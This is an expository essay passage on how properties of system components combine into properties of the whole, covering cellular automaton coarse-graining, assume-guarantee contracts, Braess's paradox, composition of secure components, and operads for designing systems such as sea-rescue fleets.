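Running the original automaton for N steps and then translating must give the same result as translating first and running the new automaton for one step. They call this coarse-graining. The translation discards detail, but the new automaton must exactly reproduce the behaviour of what remains.

Rule 146, which looks random, shows how this can work. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells, replacing 111 with 1 and every other block with 0. The blocks follow a very simple rule, in which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. This works because three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five 1s in a row. An unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever surrounds it. We can thus predict that a run of 300 will shrink to 2 after 149 steps without simulating the rest of the row.

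Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, but this does not make all 240 predictable, because the new rule is sometimes as complicated as the old one. For rule 110, one coarse-graining keeps 63 of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, which saves almost nothing. Another, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial, records only whether 01010 occurs. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched blocks of up to seven cells for translations from one elementary rule to another, and found none for the 16 remaining rules. It was still an open question whether those rules have a coarse-graining at some larger scale.

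The high success rate is related to description length. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that a full table of how blocks of four cells behave takes 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate it from the original 8-bit rule, so it is far from typical of tables that size. About a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining with blocks of two cells, which can take four values. Among randomly chosen automata with four values per cell, only about one in 16 million did. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, though they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

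### Choosing the level at which to specify

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each 1 represents a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the road into blocks of two cells and recorded only how many cars each block held. The resulting coarse-grained automaton still shows how jams and stretches of empty road develop, but not the exact position of each car. Someone who wants jams to clear within a certain time could state and check that requirement using the blocks alone.

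Physicists routinely predict aggregate quantities without tracking every part of a system. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure follows a simple law, pV = nRT. An engineer can therefore require that the pressure in a tank stay below ten bar without mentioning molecules. The paper concludes that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. That goes too far, because better variables would not make every question about rule 110 decidable. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) makes the more careful claim that some aggregate quantities may be predictable even when the full evolution is not. It also cautions that nobody has shown that legal systems or social behaviour are irreducible.

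The best level of description for a specification is one that lets engineers predict the quantities people care about without the detail it omits. Engineers have some choice, because a system may have several workable coarse descriptions, but not every average will work. The gas law, unlike the coarse-grainings of cellular automata, is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate at high pressures. An engineer who relies on such a law should list it among the domain assumptions.

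Different requirements for the same system may belong at different levels. Engineers may be able to predict a jam from the number of cars on each stretch of road, but they cannot tell from it whether two cars are about to collide. They could prove the rule about green lights from the software alone. A requirement that queues clear within half an hour after rush hour ends would also depend on a model of how people drive, which the city would have to keep comparing with real traffic.

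## When properties of the parts carry over to the whole

A traffic model can count the cars on each stretch of road instead of tracking every car, because a car's exact position has little effect on traffic further away. In 1962 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are built this way, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

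Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature within each room has evened out, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. In the short run, each room behaves nearly as if the others did not exist. In the long run, only the overall temperature of the other rooms affects it, so one thermometer per room is enough.

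Weak links shorten the description of a system. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and the modules affect each other only as wholes, an engineer has to describe 450 pairs of parts within modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 pairs in all.

Separate parts are also easier to check. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set them one by one in about 500 attempts. Verification has the same problem on a larger scale. The communication system of a modern airliner can have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ states (Fahrenberg, 2022, *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*), too many for any tool to check as a whole.

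Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all conceivable systems, just as functions with short descriptions are a tiny minority of all functions. Simon thought evolution favours them because stable modules survive when the assembly of something larger is interrupted. But he also suggested that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our understanding, so the ones we know may be a biased sample. Konrad Hinsen observes on his blog that the structure is not common in software, so engineers can't assume their own products have it.

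### One part's guarantee is another's assumption

Suppose that a program M₁ sorts a list of names and a program M₂ then looks up a name by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be searched. Binary search is reliable only on a list that is in order. An engineer can prove that M₁ always produces an ordered list, and prove separately that M₂ finds any name on the list whenever the list is ordered. Together, the programs always find the name. Computer scientists write this assume-guarantee rule as follows:

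- ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩
- ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩
- Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The left-hand brackets contain what a component may assume, and the right-hand brackets contain what it guarantees. "True" means the component assumes nothing, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components working together.

The rule holds because a combined system can do only what both of its parts allow, so its set of behaviours is the intersection of theirs. If A is true of every behaviour of M₁, it is true of every behaviour in the intersection. These are also behaviours of M₂, which guarantees P whenever A holds, so P is true of them too. The proof about M₂ does not depend on how M₁ sorts, so an engineer who replaces M₁ only has to prove that the new program also guarantees A.

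This works only if somebody writes down assumption A. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit early in its flight, so the programmers had left out a check. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and exceeded it. The conversion failed in both the main computer and its backup, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The investigators found no explanation in the code for the missing check.

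### When each part waits for the other

Many components depend on each other. Suppose a buyer's program guarantees that it will eventually pay if the goods have been shipped, and a seller's program guarantees that it will eventually ship the goods if the buyer has paid. Each guarantee supplies the assumption the other needs, but together they do not ensure that the trade happens, because both programs still meet their specifications if neither ever acts.

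The same circular reasoning is sometimes sound. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes and two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. The first guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. We can correctly conclude that both variables stay at 0. The first process also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and the second guarantees the reverse, but we can't conclude that both eventually become 1, because neither ever does.

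"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular moment. The first process to change its variable would do so while the other variable was still 0, which its specification forbids. This argument does not work for "eventually 1", a liveness property, because a process that never sets its variable to 1 does not fail at any particular moment.

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy found a condition that makes circular reasoning sound for safety properties. *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, by Jonsson and Tsay, explains that a component's guarantee must hold up to the current state whenever its assumption has held up to the preceding state. The guarantee must therefore hold in the first state regardless of the assumption. When two components each assume what the other guarantees, the later states follow by induction. If both guarantees have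 held up to step n, then both assumptions have too, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1.

The extra step is essential because, if the guarantee had to last only as long as the assumption, two components could fail at the same step and neither would violate its specification. Abadi and Lamport point out that the obvious specification, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", also permits a system to break its guarantee first, as long as its surroundings break the assumption later.

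Abadi and Lamport extended the method to guarantees that include liveness, but the assumptions must still be safety properties. In the simplest version of their theorem, the components must also change different variables, so that it is clear which component took the first wrong step.

A liveness proof needs a reason for somebody to act first. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) use arguments like those that show a program halts. Such an argument typically finds a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. No such argument can succeed for the buyer and seller unless somebody changes a program, for example so that the seller ships after a day even without payment. An attempted proof can also fail when the statement is true, because the proof rules are too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*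 shows that several sound rules cannot prove every true statement about a combined system, and the statements they miss are typically about liveness.

### Contracts

Bertrand Meyer popularised programming by contract in the 1980s, and Albert Benveniste and colleagues later developed a general theory for systems with both physical parts and software. In this theory, a contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees, each a set of behaviours. By convention, G includes every behaviour that violates A, because the guarantees apply only when the assumptions hold.

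Consider a website. Its server makes one database query per page and guarantees to deliver the page within 300 milliseconds, assuming the database answers within 250. The database guarantees an answer within 200 milliseconds, assuming it receives at most 1,000 queries a second. The theory offers several operations on such contracts:

- Refinement shows whether one component can replace another. (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂, so that the replacement assumes no more and guarantees no less. A database that answers within 100 milliseconds at up to 5,000 queries a second can replace the original.
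- Composition gives the contract of two connected components. The website delivers a page within 300 milliseconds, assuming at most 1,000 page requests a second. The server's assumption about the database has disappeared because the database meets it.
- The quotient describes a missing component. If the company has the server but no database yet, the quotient is the least demanding contract that will do, which is to answer within 250 milliseconds at up to 1,000 queries a second.
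- Merging combines contracts about different aspects of one component, such as its speed and its energy use.

The exact formula for composition, as given in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), which applies contracts to tasks that AI agents delegate, is

((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

Both guarantees must hold, and the new assumption is the weakest one that, together with them, makes both original assumptions true. For the buyer and seller, the formula correctly guarantees that either both act or neither does. For the two variables that stay at 0, it guarantees only that both stay at 0 or neither does. This is true but weaker than what Misra and Chandy's condition proves, because these sets do not record which part would have broken its guarantee first.

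The formula still refers to internal details, such as how fast the database answers, while a customer wants a contract about page requests and pages. Software has to eliminate those details, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that each specification language needs its own method. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that approximates in the safe direction, so it may produce a weaker contract for the combined system than the exact one, or a more demanding one for a missing part. For some pairs of contracts, it reports that the operation is undefined.

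Components' contracts can also match while the components interpret the same information differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning of what passes through them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, which made them too small by a factor of about 4.5.

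Errors often occur at interfaces, even around verified code. Cryspen, which develops the libcrux cryptography library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in unverified interface code and similar components, while large verified components stayed free of them. Symbolic Software disputes that the verified components were free of bugs. Besides the two errors in libcrux's specification, it reports an error in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete.

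### Does dividing a proof save work?

Leslie Lamport helped to prove the main theorem about composing specifications but doubted that it was much use. In *Composition*, Lamport (1998) argues that dividing a system into components leaves all the steps of the original proof in place and adds the work of inventing assumptions for each part. He proposes two rules of thumb. The length of a proof is proportional to the length of the system's description times the length of its invariant, a statement that stays true throughout every run. The invariant's length is proportional to the description's. Proof length therefore grows with the square of description length, so a 1,900-line description needs a proof around 1,500 times as long as a 50-line one does.

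Lamport allows two exceptions. Dividing a proof is worthwhile if the pieces are small enough for a model checker to handle automatically, and it is unavoidable if engineers want to reuse a component in systems they don't yet know. In 1997 he thought the second case was unlikely to matter in practice for at least 15 years. But this case is normal for flexible systems, since nobody knows in advance what surroundings a part will have. Proof length also matters less now that AI systems write the proofs. A contract still helps people judge whether a part suits a new use, because they can read it without reading the rest of the system.

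Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who builds verified systems, argued in 2026 that if a specification covers N separate concerns and each can interact with every other, the proof may need on the order of N² cases. For example, an email program might decrypt messages when they arrive and forward messages while their owner is on holiday. Each feature works as intended, but together they can forward a confidential message unencrypted. With 10 features there are 45 such pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. Interactions among three features at a time would add 161,700 cases for the 100 features.

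Near-decomposability helps because features that share nothing don't need a case of their own. Some programming languages partly enforce it by preventing one module from overwriting another's memory. Engineers can then usually prove properties of each module without considering the internals of the others.

### A free road that lengthens every journey

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow down every driver. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so either route takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

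The city then opens a road from A to B that is free and so short that it takes no time. The narrow road to A takes 40 minutes even if all 4,000 drivers use it, which is less than the 45-minute road to B. Anyone at A does better to cross to B and take the other narrow road, which also takes at most 40 minutes. So everyone drives from Start to A to B to End, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, while a driver who goes back to an old route needs 85.

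Every part of this system works as specified. The old roads take as long as before for a given number of cars, the new road could not be faster, and each driver picks the quickest route given what the others do. The 65-minute journey was a property of the whole network. It depended on drivers splitting evenly between routes, and the new road disrupted that split.

A traffic authority could bring the average journey slightly below 65 minutes by letting only 500 drivers use the new road. Those drivers would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. But each of the 3,500 would save time by breaking the limit, so the authority would have to enforce it.

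The properties of individual roads can still limit the harm from selfish driving across the whole network. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if the travel time on every road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, selfish driving makes the average journey at most a third longer than the best possible average on the same network. Here it is about 24% longer. The theorem holds for a network of any shape, so planners can derive this limit without knowing where anyone will build the next road.

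### Secure components in an insecure system

Daryl McCullough found in 1987 that two components that each protect secrets can reveal one when connected. He was studying computers that handle both classified and public information. In a version of his example, component A receives secret messages from outside, and A and B also send each other secret messages. At an unpredictable moment, A tells B to stop counting. Each component then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

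Alone, A reveals nothing about the messages it receives, because it sends an unpredictable number of messages and could announce "odd" or "even" whatever it has received. The same is true of B. But when the two are connected, each message between them adds one to both counts. If they have exchanged six messages and A has received one from outside, A announces "odd" and B announces "even". The announcements differ exactly when an odd number of messages has come from outside, so anyone who hears both learns something about the secret traffic.

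No single run of A is insecure. McCullough's requirement was, roughly, that for every possible run there is another with the same public events but different secret inputs, so that an observer cannot tell which took place. This is a hyperproperty in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, because it concerns the set of possible runs rather than each run separately. Connecting components removes some possible runs. That cannot violate a requirement that each run meets separately, but it can remove the alternative run that hid the secret from an observer. On its own, A could have sent any number of messages to its neighbour, but with B attached, only the numbers that fit B's announcement remain possible. Refinement also removes possible runs, so it can leak a secret in the same way.

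McCullough proposed a stronger requirement, called restrictiveness, which does carry over when components that meet it are connected. However, it excludes some components that are harmless alone, including B, which cannot send another message to change its count once A has told it to stop. Communications of the ACM's *Risks Relating to System Compositions* says that network protocols and safety certificates often fail to compose too.

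### Surprising and underivable results

People often call such results emergent. In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspects that the word has "more glitter than substance" when applied to failures. He concludes that a property is emergent only until somebody learns how to derive it. For example, traffic jams that form without any accident or bottleneck look mysterious until a model includes the need for fast cars to brake when they cannot overtake.

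By this standard, the 80-minute journey and the leaked secret are merely surprising, because both can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic from exact descriptions of the parts and their connections. Some behaviour of cellular automata is harder to work out, because the only general way to find it is to run the system, but the rules still determine it. A result is underivable in a more troubling sense if it depends on something the descriptions leave out.

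Rushby identifies two ways in which a system can fail even though engineers have verified its components and its design. One is that they overlooked a requirement. For example, Internet routers that each send updates at regular intervals can become synchronised and overload the network. Synchronisation is a property of a group, so someone specifying a single router has little reason to think of it. If engineers had required the routers to stay unsynchronised, trying to verify that requirement would have exposed the problem.

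Engineers may also have overlooked an interaction. They verify that A and B together achieve P, and that A and C together achieve Q, but P fails when all three are present. In July 2002 two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance computers correctly coordinated their instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

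The rule that adding a component only removes behaviours holds if the proof about A and B covers everything their surroundings might do. An argument that the two computers keep aircraft apart has to assume that the pilots follow the computers' instructions, and the controller made that assumption false. Rushby describes such interactions as overlooked assumptions, and reports that the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

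One remedy is to deliberately keep the links between components weak. Engineers can give each program its own memory and fixed time slots on the processor, so that a faulty program cannot disturb the others, and they can add monitors that check assumptions while the system runs. Rushby hopes these measures would let properties of components combine "reasonably safely". They do not stop components from affecting each other physically. Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks had no function in common, but in July 2000 a piece of a burst tyre struck a wing, the tank inside ruptured and the aircraft crashed.

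### Proving more in order to trust less

Adding parts to a proof brings in more interactions, but it can also reduce what people have to trust. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, gives the example of a processor's instruction set, the list of commands that programs can give the processor. Instruction set manuals are long and full of typing errors, and a formal version may have errors too. If engineers prove only that a program works on a processor that follows the formal version, any mistake in that version can make their result meaningless.

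Suppose they also prove, from the same description, that the processor's design carries out the instructions. The combined theorem might then state only that when certain bytes arrive on one channel, certain other bytes leave on another, without mentioning instructions. This is the assume-guarantee rule again, in which A appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. If A is wrong, either one of the two proofs fails or the mistake makes no difference to P.

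Chlipala's essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a light bulb controlled over the internet, for which he and colleagues proved the software, compiler and processor correct together. The trusted base contains only the top specification, which defines what the bulb should do, and the bottom one, which defines the meaning of the hardware description language.

The benefit depends on using one proof system and a single definition of each interface. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item of a list of 100. The programmer's proof may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof may treat it as an error after which anything is allowed, including deleting the program's safety checks. Each proof is correct, but the two can't be combined. This is a practical obstacle because researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal accounts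 of the C language, computer memory and other things that proofs about programs rely on, according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*.

A larger proof also guarantees only the properties stated in its final theorem. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, exploit processors that start work on instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. This early work leaves traces in fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing later operations. A theorem about which bytes come out would hold despite this leak, because it does not cover timing. Chlipala therefore recommends including the time of every observable event in the theorem.

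The 8,000 lines that describe ARM instructions in the Signal proofs could be removed from the trusted base in this way if someone proved that a processor's design follows that description. A description of the hardware language would replace them. Most of the other 18,000 lines would have to stay because they define what Signal is supposed to protect.

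## Wiring diagrams and operads as a language for systems

Contracts, secrecy requirements and travel times each need their own rule for getting from the parts to the whole. Some mathematicians want a general theory of such rules. They use category theory, which studies how things combine and which translations from one kind of thing to another preserve the combinations. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, call this branch categorical systems theory. They leave "system" undefined, because one engineer may mean a set of equations and another a circuit diagram. The theory assumes only that every system has an interface through which everything passing between the system and its surroundings must go. This is already a strong assumption, since no interface in Concorde's design included a piece of tyre hitting a wing.

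### Boxes inside boxes

A wiring diagram shows several boxes inside a larger one, with wires joining them to each other and to the edge of the larger box. For the earlier website example, one diagram puts a server and a database inside a box called "website". Another puts a website and a payment service inside a box called "shop". Substituting the first diagram into the second gives a shop with three parts.

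An operad is a collection of such plans together with a rule for nesting them. It consists of:

- types, which are the kinds of box, each with its own interface;
- operations, which are the plans for fitting boxes of certain types into a larger box;
- composition, which is the rule for substituting one plan into another.

The order of substitution must not matter. An engineer who expands the website first and then the payment service must get the same diagram as one who does the reverse.

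The operad contains only types of box and plans for combining them, not actual servers or databases. An algebra of the operad states what may fill each type of box. For every plan, it also gives a rule for calculating what fills the outer box from what fills the inner ones. One operad can have many algebras. For example, one algebra might fill the boxes with programs and connect them, while another might fill the boxes with prices and add them.

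*Operads for complex system design specification, analysis and synthesis* (Foley, Breiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a laser instrument for measuring length at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One plan divides the instrument by function, into length measurement and temperature regulation. A second divides it into sensors and actuators. Both expand into the same diagram of six components, so every algebra has to give the same answer for both. In the paper's simple model of faults, the first plan attributes 60% of errors to temperature regulation and 80% of those to a temperature bath, or 48% of the total. The second attributes 72% of errors to the actuators and two thirds of those to the bath, which is again 48%. If two teams had estimated these figures separately and reached different totals for the bath, at least one would have made a mistake.

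### Two machines in series

Spivak, a mathematician, found a case in which an algebra saves a lot of calculation. Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, considers machines with a set of states. A machine's current state determines its output, and its state and input together determine its next state. The first machine in his example receives T or F and outputs a colour:

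| State | Output | Next state on T | Next state on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Red | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Green | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Blue | 1 | 4 |

The second machine receives the colour and outputs Up or Down:

| State | Output | Next state on Red | Next state on Blue | Next state on Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Up | p | p | q |
| q | Down | p | r | q |
| r | Up | q | r | p |

A steady state is one that a machine stays in for as long as its input stays the same. On T, the first machine has one steady state, which is 2, with output Red. On F it has two, 1 and 4, both with output Blue. Its steady-state matrix counts these by input and output:

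| Input | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The matrix for the second machine is:

| Input | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 2 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 |

Wired in series, the machines have 4 × 3 = 12 joint states. A joint state is steady exactly when the first machine is steady on the outside input and the second is steady on the colour it receives. To count the steady states for input F and output Up, we therefore multiply the two machines' counts for each colour and add the results, which gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. This is the rule for multiplying matrices, and the whole product is:

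| Input | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 0 |

The combined machine has five steady states, and all of them output Up. We found this without writing out its table, which would have 24 entries.

A measurement respects composition if measuring the parts and combining the results always gives the same answer as combining the parts and measuring the whole. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining has the same form, but involves running an automaton instead of combining parts. Spivak proved that the steady-state matrix respects every wiring diagram, including those that place machines side by side or contain feedback. For feedback, one adds the entries in which the signal sent back equals the signal received.

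The matrix does not show which steady state a system will reach, or whether it will reach one at all. An example is the pair of processes from the section on composition that copy each other's variables. Each has one steady state on input 0, with output 0, and one on input 1, with output 1. Connecting them in a loop gives two steady states, one with both variables at 0 and one with both at 1. If the variables start out different and both processes copy at the same moment, the values swap forever and the system reaches neither steady state.

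The saving can still be large. In Spivak's example of a network of three-state cells, a full table would need 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 rows, while the steady-state matrix is 16 by 16. Adding cells inside the network makes the table exponentially longer but doesn't change the size of the matrix. The intermediate matrices can be larger if many wires run between the parts, so the method works best on systems that are nearly decomposable.

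### Emergence as a failed equation

Many measurements do not respect composition. Adam (2017), in *Systems, Generativity and Interactional Effects*, a thesis at MIT, uses this failure to define a kind of emergence. Let s ∨ s′ be the system that results from joining s and s′, and let φ(s) be what an observer records about s. Adam calls φ a veil because it hides the rest of the system. The veil has generative effects if, for some pair of systems,

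φ(s ∨ s′) ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(s′)

In words, the observer's records of the parts, once combined, do not account for what the observer sees in the whole.

*Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) gives an example with three points, which we can think of as towns a, b and c. One bus company runs between a and b, and another runs between b and c. An observer records only whether a passenger can get from a to c. The passenger can't make the trip with either company alone, but can by using both.

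The effect disappears if the observer records more. Suppose the record shows which towns each company connects, and the observer merges any groups that share a town. The first company connects a with b and the second connects b with c, so the merged group contains a, b and c. This record still omits a lot, such as whether a company that connects three towns runs two routes or three.

Adam wants a systematic way to find the extra information an observer needs. For the buses, Adam and Dahleh translate the problem into algebra by treating each town as a vector and each route as the difference between its two ends. A passenger can get from a to c exactly when some combination of the available differences equals a − c. Neither company's routes are enough alone, but together they are, because (a − b) + (b − c) = a − c. When a problem can be translated this way, we can use standard algebra to measure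 what the veil loses.

On this definition, whether a system is emergent depends on what the observer records about it. Generative effects never appear if the observer records everything, though there may be many if the observer records very little. This fits Rushby's suspicion of the word "emergent", but it also lets engineers check whether the facts they keep about each part are enough to predict the fact they care about.

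The definition covers less than the word "emergence" does. Adam and Dahleh require that enlarging a system never remove anything from what the observer records. Bus connections meet this condition because a new route never cuts off a town, but journey times don't, since a new road shortens journeys in one city and lengthens them in another. Braess's paradox therefore falls outside the definition, at least when the observer records only the journey time.

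### Planning a rescue at sea

The largest engineering trial of operads began in 2015, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched a programme called CASCADE. DARPA's *Complex Adaptive System Composition and Design Environment* describes large combinations of systems as "currently impossible to systematically design" with existing tools. The agency wanted both a formal language for composing systems and designs that could respond to unexpected events.

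*The Grothendieck Construction in Categorical Network Theory* (Moeller, 2021) describes one of the problems, in which boats, planes and drones search for sailors who have fallen overboard in a hurricane. They should not search one area twice while neglecting another. If the storm disables a searcher, the others have to take over its area and may have one more person to rescue.

Moeller worked on this with the mathematician John Baez and the company Metron. They had expected to use existing operads, but Baez and Foley (2020) report in *Operads for Designing Systems of Systems* that one of the first applications, radio links between pairs of aircraft, needed new mathematics. Baez, Foley and colleagues (2017) set out the resulting general method in *Network Models*. A network model defines a kind of network and how to combine networks of that kind, and each network model produces an operad.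 For example, two plans may both include a link between the same two aircraft. If links are either present or absent, the combined plan has one link. If each link carries a number, such as flights per day, the designer might want to add the numbers or keep the larger one.

An algebra then supplies the physical details. In the radio example, a plan lists possible links between numbered aircraft, while the algebra contains actual aircraft with positions and adds a link only if the two aircraft are close enough. The same plan can produce different networks depending on where the aircraft are.

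The team also designed rescue fleets for disasters like the 1979 Fastnet yacht race, in which 19 people died, and the 1998 Sydney to Hobart race, in which six died. They used eight types of asset, from ports and ships to small quadcopter drones. A short file listed which types could carry which, such as a ship carrying a helicopter that carried a quadcopter. Software generated fleets that followed these rules and stayed within a budget, and estimated how well each would search. The best fleets used fast carriers such as helicopters to bring many cheap searchers to the scene.

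The input figures explain much of this result. In Foley and colleagues' example data, a quadcopter scans as wide a strip of sea as a helicopter. It searches at 35 knots instead of 90 but costs $15,000 instead of $9 million, so it covers about 39% as much sea per hour for one six-hundredth of the price. Anyone who doubts the recommended fleet should question these figures, because an operad cannot check them.

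The team later used similar operads, whose types can include a place and a time, to plan what each craft should do. A helicopter can refuel from a tanker aircraft only if both are at the same place at the same time, so a plan in which they miss each other cannot be written down. Commercial scheduling software then searched for good plans, but Baez and Foley concede that it could handle only problems that were small compared with real rescues.

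### Relating one system to another

Libkind and Myers think operads alone omit the important matter of how one system relates to another. They call such a relation a map. For example, one system may refine another, simulate it or be a coarse-grained version of it. A steady state is also a map, from a trivial system that never changes into the system being studied. In Spivak's first machine, the map for state 2 also picks out the constant input T and the constant output Red, so it must relate the two systems' interfaces as well as their states. Several earlier theories allowed maps only between systems with the same interface.

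Their double operadic theory has two directions of combination: systems plug together into larger systems, and maps follow one another, as when an engineer refines a design twice. The theory also gives conditions under which the two directions fit together. For example, if a website's new server and new database refine the old ones, and both refinements are compatible with the wiring, then the new website refines the old website.

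Libkind and Myers say that one can often derive some of a system's behaviour from its parts and then study how this differs from the system's actual behaviour, but they do not promise that the parts will always determine how the whole behaves. They plan to extend the theory to assume-guarantee reasoning by attaching evidence to each system, such as a proof that it is stable, and combining the evidence when the systems are combined.

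Their worked examples are mathematical and include machines of the kind Spivak used. Software does exist for the older operadic theory. AlgebraicJulia, a collection of free programming libraries, lets researchers build epidemic models by joining smaller models, such as one of infection and one of vaccination.

### What engineers have gained

An operad organises models but does not supply them. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the interactions between components as an input, that some problems do not break into parts, and that a useful measurement is not guaranteed to respect composition. Their example is a group of bodies moving under gravity. The law of attraction is simple and well known, but every body pulls on all the others all the time, so there are no weak links at which to divide the problem.

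They answer that any method would need the same facts, and that operads need very few of them. Adding buoys to the rescue problem takes a few more entries in a file. Keeping the facts separate from the search also lets engineers change one without rewriting the other. In another DARPA project, a program designed machines such as catapults by repeatedly combining and altering earlier designs. The operad ruled out designs whose parts could not fit together, so the program wasted far fewer simulations on them.

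This defence is reasonable, but it establishes only convenience and consistency. An engineer could have written the list of carriers and the fleet search in an ordinary programming language. Foley and colleagues do not compare their results with those of engineers who worked without operads, and they list measuring the effect on computing time as an open problem. They also acknowledge that chip designers have divided up enormous designs for decades without this mathematics, and they call the software needed to exploit it fully "daunting".

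Spivak's theorem is more useful because it replaces a long calculation with a short one. The series case needs no category theory, as the two machines show. Category theory is used to prove that the rules for series, parallel and feedback connections agree however an engineer nests the boxes, so nobody has to check each new arrangement.

Flexibility is harder to get this way. The operad for the rescue fleets allows any combination of the listed relationships, including many that no designer considered. But if a crew could launch a drone from a type of boat that the file doesn't list as a carrier, the software would never generate that option. Somebody would have to think of it and add it to the file, which is much harder during a storm than before one.

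## Programming languages for large collectives of devices and agents

The software that planned rescue fleets could propose only combinations that somebody had listed. Other researchers have tried to write programs that need no such list, for groups of devices whose number and positions nobody knows in advance. Computer scientists use the term "collective adaptive system" for a large, changing population of devices or agents that people program to act together. Programmers normally write instructions for each machine and then find out, often by simulation, what the machines do together. In many languages for collective adaptive systems, the programmer instead states what the whole group should do, such as showing everyone the way to the nearest exit, and software derives the instructions for each device.

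### Computers in a coat of paint

In the 1990s, researchers at MIT expected that factories would soon make tiny processors so cheaply that builders could mix them into paint. A bridge coated with this paint could report its traffic and wind loads. In *Amorphous Computing*, Abelson, Allen and colleagues (1999) asked how to get planned behaviour from huge numbers of these processors when some are faulty and nobody controls where they land. Sussman, who later made a biological argument against requiring proofs, was a co-author. In their model, every processor runs the same program. A processor does not know its position, shares no clock with the others and can communicate only with those nearby.

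A particle can still estimate how far it is from a chosen starting particle. The starting particle sends a message containing a count, and every particle that receives it stores the count, adds one and passes it on, ignoring any higher count that arrives later. If messages travel up to r metres, a particle that is n steps from the start is roughly nr metres away. The same counts can mark a line between two particles, A and B. Once the counts from A reach B, B notifies the neighbour its count came from, which is one step closer to A. That neighbour does the same, and so on back to A.

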